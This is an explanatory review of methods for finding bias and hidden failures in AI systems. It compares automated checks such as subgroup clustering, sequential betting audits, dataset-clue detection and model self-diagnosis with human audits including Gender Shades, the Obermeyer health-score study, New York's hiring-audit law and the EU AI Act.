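The group with the lowest accuracy, A5, consists almost entirely of images in which the model detected an enlarged heart. The model's sensitivity in this group is 0.98, and its specificity, the share of normal hearts that it correctly calls normal, is 0.02. Because the model labels nearly every heart in A5 as enlarged, its accuracy there is about equal to the share of patients who have the condition. Its accuracy of 0.61 therefore implies that about 61% of the patients in A5 had an enlarged heart.

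Dividing cases by the model's predictions creates a gap of this kind even if the model treats every kind of patient alike. Across the whole test set, the model had an accuracy of 0.87, a sensitivity of 0.47 and a specificity of 0.94. For every 1,000 images, this works out at roughly the following:

| | Model detects an enlarged heart | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart enlarged | 70 | 80 | 150 |
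| Heart normal | 50 | 800 | 850 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 58% | 91% | 87% |

Sorting the images by prediction alone, which requires no clustering, therefore gives accuracies of 0.58 for positive predictions and 0.91 for negative ones, almost the same range as the 15 discovered groups. This shows that the model's positive predictions are often wrong, but not which patients it serves badly.

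Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the condition's prevalence may explain part of the accuracy gap. They note that sensitivity and AUROC, which do not depend directly on prevalence, also varied. But selecting cases by prediction affects those measures too. In the table above, sensitivity is 100% among the positive predictions and zero among the negative ones. AUROC also tends to fall within a group whose scores are all similar, because similar scores give less basis for ranking the cases. A5 was the only group in the study whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the other images.

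*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, an earlier study by the same team (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), explains how they chose γ, the weight on predictions. They increased it until the gaps had grown but the groups still had recognisable features in common, and settled on 10 for chest X-rays and 50 for skin lesions. In the skin images, they found a group of 738 lesions on which the model was right only 5% of the time. Only 17 of those lesions were malignant, so the model must have called at least 684 harmless ones malignant. This may be a real weakness, but a search that gives predictions so much weight would tend to group false alarms together anyway.

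A fairer test would compare the discovered groups with groups formed from predictions alone. It would also include groups defined by combinations of recorded attributes, as SubROC does, since single attributes usually produce large groups with small differences.

Some of the evidence for clustering is stronger. The 2026 study added two artificial marks to X-rays and trained a model on images in which the marks were more common among patients with an enlarged heart. Clustering separated all four combinations of the marks without using any record of which images had them. In the original images, it also found a group, A10, in which many images showed pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy on 200 images labelled for pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With so few images, that improvement could easily be due to chance.

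Clustering also doesn't replace comparisons between groups of people. In the recorded data, the model detected 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients and 47% overall, but it raised more false alarms for Black patients, and its accuracy was 83% for them compared with 87% overall. None of the discovered groups corresponded to Black patients, so a hospital that relied only on clustering could miss this difference.

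### Whether people can describe the groups correctly

Clustering produces groups of images, but developers need a description they can act on, such as "the model misses stop signs in snow". In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can write such descriptions correctly. They recruited 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning and used a model that detects objects in everyday photographs.

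Each participant looked at 12 sets of 20 photographs. Domino had selected some of the sets, and another clustering program, PlaneSpot, had selected others. The rest were random samples of the model's errors. For each set, the participant described a kind of photograph on which the model seemed to do badly. The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs that fitted the description and ran the model on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its usual accuracy for that object.

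| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, but the difference between PlaneSpot and random errors could be due to chance. The percentages cover only 136 of the 180 descriptions, because the researchers could not find at least 15 suitable photographs for each of the others.

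Descriptions of sets that looked coherent were no more likely to be correct. When a participant's description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a set selected by Domino or PlaneSpot, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of those programs' sets. Three participants described each set, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the sets that the programs selected.

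Johnson and colleagues suggest that the programs mislead people because they look for errors. Suppose a model detects broccoli in 90% of 1,000 photographs of broccoli on pizza. A program can still pick out 20 of the 100 failures and describe them as "broccoli on pizza", although the model does well on most photographs that fit that description. To find out how well the model does on the whole group, the user has to test it on new photographs that match the description, including ones it gets right.

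The 2026 chest X-ray study replaced human descriptions with statistical comparisons, but its results suggest the same problem. Bissoto and colleagues describe one group, A0, as men with a high body mass index (BMI). The model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts in this group, and the researchers suggest that a doctor assess patients with these characteristics. But the model detected 48% among all men and 47% among all patients with a BMI above 40, about the same as its overall rate. When a different network supplied the features, clustering found a group described as older patients. Sensitivity was 17% in that group, compared with 45% for all patients over 60.

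These comparisons don't rule out a problem among men with a high BMI, because the study gives no figure for that combination. But they show that the descriptions are too broad to use for deciding who needs a doctor's assessment. A hospital could instead flag new patients whose X-rays the software assigns to the group, which would give a useful warning even if nobody could explain what the group's members had in common.

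### Checking a suspicion as the results come in

Testing a description requires correct answers for new cases, which are often expensive. An auditor may check ten cases, notice that several errors concern housing, check more cases about housing, and stop once the problem seems clear. Ordinary significance tests do not allow this, because if an auditor recalculates the p-value after every case and never has to stop, the p-value will eventually fall below 5% even when the model has no fault.

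Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this with a method called testing by betting. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the model is right at least, say, 83% of the time in every group above a certain size. Before each case, the auditor chooses a group, using all the results so far, and draws a case from it at random. If the auditor bets that accuracy is only 63%, the money changes as follows:

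after a right answer: money × 0.63 / 0.83 = money × 0.76

after a wrong answer: money × 0.37 / 0.17 = money × 2.18

Each right answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.76, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 2.18. If the model is right 83% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.83 × 0.76 + 0.17 × 2.18 = 1, so the auditor gains nothing on average. If the model does better than that, the auditor loses money on average. In either case, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, whichever groups the auditor chooses and whenever the auditor stops. Six wrong answers and four right ones would turn $1 into about $35, enough to reject the claim that the model is right at least 83% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the model's true accuracy for a group is 60%, the auditor would need roughly 20 cases to reject the claim.

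Because all the bets share one pot of money, the auditor doesn't need a separate correction for each group tried. The auditor still has to draw cases at random from the chosen group. Picking only the photographs that look hardest would show that hard photographs exist, but not that the model does badly on the group as a whole.

Zhou and colleagues also let the auditor pass a model. After a set number of cases, the auditor starts a second series of bets, this time that accuracy in the chosen groups is high enough. Passing shows only that this auditor did not find a failing group. In simulations with a model that did badly on chemistry questions, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed it because they were poor at looking for faults, even though they had followed the rules correctly.

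Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on software that uses a language model to extract facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing or substance use, from clinical notes. The software agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor learned to choose more cases from the categories with the lowest agreement, although it received only the text, not the category names. The researchers have not yet tested the method with human auditors, who may search less systematically but can use knowledge that is not in the data.

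### Searching the training data for misleading clues

Developers can look for some problems before training a model. In July 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration published a tool for this purpose, called G-AUDIT, in *npj Digital Medicine*. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives the example of skin cancer photographs from two clinics that used different cameras. One clinic treated mainly high-risk patients, so a model trained on the photographs could learn to associate a certain camera with cancer. One clinic also often placed a ruler beside the skin lesion, and the model could learn to associate rulers with cancer in the same way.

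Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, an earlier version of the paper, explain how the tool ranks such risks. It calculates two numbers for every recorded attribute, such as age, clinic or image size. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the correct label:

utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute)

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used to analyse ensembles. Suppose half of the photographs come from a clinic where 60% of lesions are cancer, and half from a clinic where 20% are. Overall, 40% are cancer, which gives an entropy of 0.673. Once the clinic is known, the average entropy is 0.587, so the clinic's utility is 0.086. (The tool also adjusts for the number of categories.)

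Detectability measures how well another model can work out the attribute from the photograph alone. A misleading clue is dangerous only if it is detectable and also predicts the diagnosis. A clinic's name may predict cancer well, but a model can't use it if the photographs contain no trace of the clinic. The tool's forerunner, *Data AUDIT* (2023), used the same two measures to find almost invisible marks that researchers had added to medical images.

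The table shows part of the results for a collection of 25,331 skin images.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image height probably stand in for the camera or clinic. A model could still infer the images' original height even though software had resized them all to the same dimensions. To estimate the possible harm, the researchers added an artificial mark about as informative as these attributes, trained a model, and tested it on images where the mark pointed to the wrong diagnosis. The AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since a real clinic is unlikely to reverse the pattern completely.

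In intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were gaps in the data, such as a missing temperature. A model could therefore learn from a hospital's recording habits and might fail if those habits change. But the tool cannot determine whether using an attribute is wrong. Age may predict an illness for good medical reasons, so someone who understands the illness has to judge whether an attribute is useful or misleading.

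The low utility of skin colour means only that cancer was about equally common across the recorded skin colours. A model could still work less well on dark skin, because the dataset could contain too few images of patients with dark skin or more diagnostic mistakes for them. G-AUDIT also covers only recorded attributes, so it would not list rulers unless someone had noted which photographs contained them.

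### Asking a language model about its own text

For text, developers can ask the model itself to look for bias. Schick, Udupa and Schütze proposed this in 2021 in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*. Their method shows a language model a passage and asks whether it contains, for example, a threat or an attack on someone's identity. It then compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two possible answers:

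score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.12 and "No" 0.04, the score is 0.75. Larger models did better in the researchers' tests. The reference ratings came from Perspective, a program that scores comments for toxicity, so the tests measured agreement with other software rather than with people. Most of the categories covered openly offensive language, which is easier to recognise than a stereotype in polite text.

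Agreement with human raters needs careful measurement because biased passages may be rare. Suppose people judge 50 of 1,000 passages to be biased. A model that always answers "No" agrees with them 95% of the time but finds nothing. A model that finds 30 of the 50 and wrongly flags 40 others agrees only 94% of the time, although it is far more useful. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

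It is zero for the model that always answers "No" and 0.47 for the other model. Results also need to be separated by kind of bias.

Drenkow and colleagues used 5,201 medical-record passages that experts had checked for language that stigmatises patients. Whether a word is stigmatising often depends on context. For example, "claims" can cast doubt on a patient who "claims to brush their teeth", but it is harmless in a note about insurance claims. A model that has learned to treat doubting language about patients as normal may both write it and judge it neutral. Asking the same model again is not an independent check, but a person or a differently trained model may notice the problem.

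## What human bias audits find, and how self-diagnosis compares

People who audit a system for bias judge it against an outside standard. They also choose which groups to compare, which cases to use and how large a gap between groups to accept, and each choice limits what the audit can find.

### How auditors design a test

An audit that compares a hiring tool's results only by sex and race cannot reveal a disadvantage for older or disabled applicants. Comparing one characteristic at a time can also miss a fault that affects particular combinations of characteristics, as in the earlier example of rural women and urban men. Many systems don't record people's race, so auditors often have to ask people their race or label the cases themselves.

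Auditors then need test cases. They can collect real ones with known answers, or build pairs that are identical except for one characteristic. Suppose they give a hiring tool 1,000 pairs of résumés in which only the first name differs, one typical of men and the other of women:

| | Woman accepted | Woman rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man accepted | 280 | 60 |
| Man rejected | 20 | 640 |

The tool accepted 34% of the men and 30% of the women. The name changed the decision in 80 pairs, with the tool accepting only the man in 60 and only the woman in 20. Such an uneven split would be very unlikely if the name had no consistent effect. Because the résumés in each pair differ only in the name, the test can't show whether the tool also penalises something more common among women, such as a career break.

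The result of a bias audit can depend on which measure it uses. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 30 of 100 in another. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. This lender would pass an audit of error rates, but an audit of approval rates would find that the second group gets loans half as often as the first.

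Somebody also has to judge whether a gap is acceptable. In US hiring, auditors often use the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate suggests discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, so the tool just passes. With groups this small, chance could easily produce the gap. In groups of 10,000, rates of 50% and 47.5% would pass with a ratio of 0.95, although chance would rarely produce that gap.

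The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard. US courts distinguish disparate treatment (treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic) from disparate impact (a neutral rule that disadvantages a group). Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, note that regulators and courts have no uniform way of measuring unlawful bias in areas such as lending, housing and employment.

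### Access and incentives

A company's own staff can examine the training data and test a model before release, but the company has little reason to publish bad results. Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021) describes a review of the documentation for a dozen commercial hospital models from Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records. Most of the documentation contained no information on tests for bias by race, ethnicity or sex. Epic may have run tests that it did not document, but a hospital choosing a model could not know whether it had.

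A company can also commission an outside auditor, who depends on the client for data and future work. But the client may not have the data. Most employers lease hiring software, and according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York's hiring law, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data and internal software.

Independent researchers can choose their own questions and publish what they find, but they usually have to test a system from outside. Of two well-known independent audits, one used only what any customer could buy, while the other had access to a system's inputs, scores and eventual outcomes.

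### Gender Shades

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that labelled photographed faces as male or female (*Gender Shades*, 2018). None of the three companies published accuracy figures on standard tests of this task.

The researchers first examined two existing collections of faces. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 59.4% of the 500 people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4%, about 22 people, were darker-skinned women. In Adience, darker-skinned women made up 7.4%. Neither collection had enough darker-skinned women to measure an error rate for them reliably.

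Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. Three annotators labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type, using a six-point scale. The researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set.

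The table gives the share of each group that each program mislabelled.

| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(The paper defines its error rate as one minus precision, but the figures for the groups add up to the overall rates only if they are shares of people.)

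An unbalanced test set would have hidden much of this. If IBM's program kept its error rate for each group on a test set with IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would be about 5%, compared with 12.1% on the balanced set. Comparing only women with men would also have understated the problem, since IBM's error rate for all women was 20.3%.

Buolamwini and Gebru conclude that image quality doesn't fully account for the gap. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, so the researchers checked the South African portraits alone, which had consistent lighting and included people of many skin colours. In that set, Microsoft's program mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else. The researchers also caution that skin colour may not be the direct cause, because it may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training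 data.

Flagging low-confidence results might have revealed part of the problem. Only IBM's program gave confidence scores, which were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A strict threshold would therefore have flagged darker-skinned women more often. But the program was right for only 65.3% of them, so even the lowest scores in their range were too high, and a threshold of 0.7 would have flagged few of its mistakes. The flags would also have marked only individual photographs, so somebody would still have had to sort the photographs by sex and skin colour to find the pattern.

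A year later, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested new versions of the three programs on the same portraits. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17.0% for IBM, 4.1% for Face++ and 1.5% for Microsoft. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This suggests that public criticism led the named companies to improve their products but had little effect on their competitors. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the gender label.

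### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one widely used algorithm with data from a large academic hospital. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

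The program used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to give each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for extra help, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers linked the scores to medical records and counted each patient's active chronic illnesses. At the same score, Black patients had more of these illnesses than White patients, as well as more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate how this gap affected places on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

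The program's developers had trained it to predict the cost of care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. It did this about equally well for both groups:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, time off work, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

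None of the usual detectors would have flagged this. A confidence score estimates whether the cost prediction is right, and these predictions were usually about equally accurate for both groups. An OOD detector looks for unusual records, but Black patients made up 12% of the patient-years in this hospital and their claims were ordinary. A rule for blank fields would find nothing either, because a visit that never took place leaves no empty field in the claims. Even an automated search for badly served groups would check the predictions against cost, so it might show that the program slightly underestimated Black patients' costs, but it would not detect that they were sicker.

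A human auditor who accepted cost as the correct answer would have passed the program too. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they compared the scores with a second outcome, health. Once somebody supplies that outcome, software can easily make the comparison.

To test the explanation, the researchers trained their own models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illnesses. The model that predicted chronic illnesses was worse at finding expensive patients, with its highest-risk group accounting for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model that predicted total cost.

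Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Their share was 18.3% in a simulation that selected patients at the same rates as the doctors but chose at random among those with similar scores. Choosing the patients who were predicted to have the most chronic illnesses would have raised the share to 29.2%. The doctors reviewed only patients whom the score had already selected, and reviewing them one at a time gave the doctors little chance to notice a fault in what the score was designed to predict.

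The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. Working with the researchers, it tried having the software predict a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess of chronic illnesses among Black patients at the same score by 84%. In October 2019, New York State's health and financial regulators wrote to the software's owner, UnitedHealth, to demand that it address the problem.

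### New York's hiring audits

Few audits have data this good, and a law that requires audits doesn't guarantee good data. New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission yearly audits of certain hiring software since July 2023. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for the results on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13.

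These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer without a published report may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may have an audit it prefers not to publish. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty.

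Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audits. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year according to the study. A published audit with bad results could help applicants bring a discrimination claim that costs much more.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, and 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with earlier research, cited in their paper, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. That research covered 13 reports containing 386 ratios, about 30 each, so even if every report had one low ratio, more than 96% of the ratios would still be above 0.8.

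Missing group data could change many of these results. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a group's selection rate could move if all x unknown applicants belonged to it:

lowest rate = selected / (applicants + x)

highest rate = (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

In the city's example, the tool selects 47% of women (555 of 1,181) and 48% of men, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.98. Another 250 applicants are of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would fall to 38.8% and their impact ratio to 0.81. With 300 unknown applicants, the ratio could be 0.78. Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The figure was 28% when the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the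 same mix of groups as the known ones.

The law gives auditors a lot of freedom in choosing data. They may combine records from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. They may also use test data if real data are too scarce, and 16% of the reports did. In some of these, the auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, which gives every group about the same result however the tool scores real applicants.

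The required measure can also fail to detect disparities in whom an employer selects. For tools that score applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 500 in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 70 come from one group and 30 from the other, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

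The law covers race and sex but not age or disability, and it lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. It also doesn't require the auditor to be willing to report failure. One auditor stated whether each tool had passed, but Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the reviewers' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. It agreed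 to most of the recommended changes.

It has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner has more money and staff, including a data analysis division, and has made algorithmic decisions an early focus. Federal policy has moved the other way. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, criticises the Trump administration for attacking the protection against disparate impact. Burrows argues that under this protection, any screening device must measure what the job requires. An impact ratio doesn't show whether a device meets that requirement.

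### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules on both missing data and bias for developers of high-risk systems, which include software used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Under Article 10, developers must identify gaps in their data that would prevent them from complying with the Act, and work out how to address those gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Developers must also look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them.

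Article 10 also addresses the lack of group data that weakens New York's audits. It lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when other data would not be enough and this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must restrict access to these data and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be appropriately accurate throughout their life and to cope as well as possible with errors and faults. Developers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. The Act sets no general minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between groups. For most of the uses it lists, including hiring, developers assess their own compliance, so the required bias checks are mainly internal audits.

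These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so developers need to check the current text of the Act for the dates that apply.

### Comparing the two approaches by type of fault

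The table compares what each approach can find, how soon, and with what data.

| Fault | Automated check | Human audit | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent field | Finds it before the model runs, if the field is on a list | Can find, often months later, that one group's records have more gaps | List of expected fields; for the audit, each person's group |
| Blinded sensor | Can find it within seconds, unless the same cause disables the detector | Finds patterns after tests or accidents | Image scores or a second sensor; accident records |
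| Unfamiliar input | Finds very different inputs at once but misses many similar ones | Finds the weakness if auditors think to test such inputs | Training examples; examples of likely outsiders |
| Ambiguous case | Finds it at once, if confidence is calibrated | Comes too late for the single case | Held-out cases with known answers |
| Hidden failing group | Can find it once enough correct answers are known | Finds it if auditors choose that group | Cases with known answers, and often group labels |
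| Wrong target | Does not find it | Finds it if auditors question the target | A separate measure of the real goal |
| Unequal outcome despite equal accuracy | Can calculate it within seconds, if someone asks for it | Finds it at the next audit | Decisions and group labels |
| Selective denial of service | Misses it, because the false flags look like caution | Finds it by comparing confidence with accuracy in each group | Reference cases with known answers and groups |

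Software can catch faults much sooner than audits can. A fault that appears at a random time between yearly audits will last six months on average before the next one, while a detector that checks every input can stop the first bad answer. Audits can also easily miss rare faults. Zhou and colleagues note that developers often test AI systems on only 10 to 50 chosen cases. If a fault affects 2% of inputs, even a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them.

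An outside check matters most when one cause affects both the system and its detector, as may have happened in the Tesla crashes.

Software can easily compute unequal outcomes, and a company could run New York's calculation every day. But software can't settle whether a lower selection rate for one group is unfair, or whether the tool should be choosing people on that basis at all. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish statistical bias in data and models from human bias and from systemic bias in institutions, and argue that most current remedies focus on the statistical kind. A statistical check of the health score's cost predictions, for example, would have found little wrong.

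There is little evidence from systems that have had both kinds of check. IBM's confidence scores gave some warning about darker-skinned women but understated the problem. In the chest X-ray study by Bissoto and colleagues, clustering missed the extra false alarms for Black patients that a comparison by race revealed. Two such different cases can't show which approach finds more faults overall, but in both, comparing results by recorded group revealed something that the automated signal had missed or understated.

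The two approaches can also be used together. Zhou and colleagues recommend combining experts' knowledge with a data-driven search, because experts can suggest likely faults when data are scarce and a systematic search can cover cases nobody thought of. Hospital doctors, for example, might suspect that a score underestimates illness in patients who seldom see a specialist. Software could then search thousands of records for the groups with the largest gap between score and illness, and the doctors could check a random sample from each group, including patients the system had not flagged.
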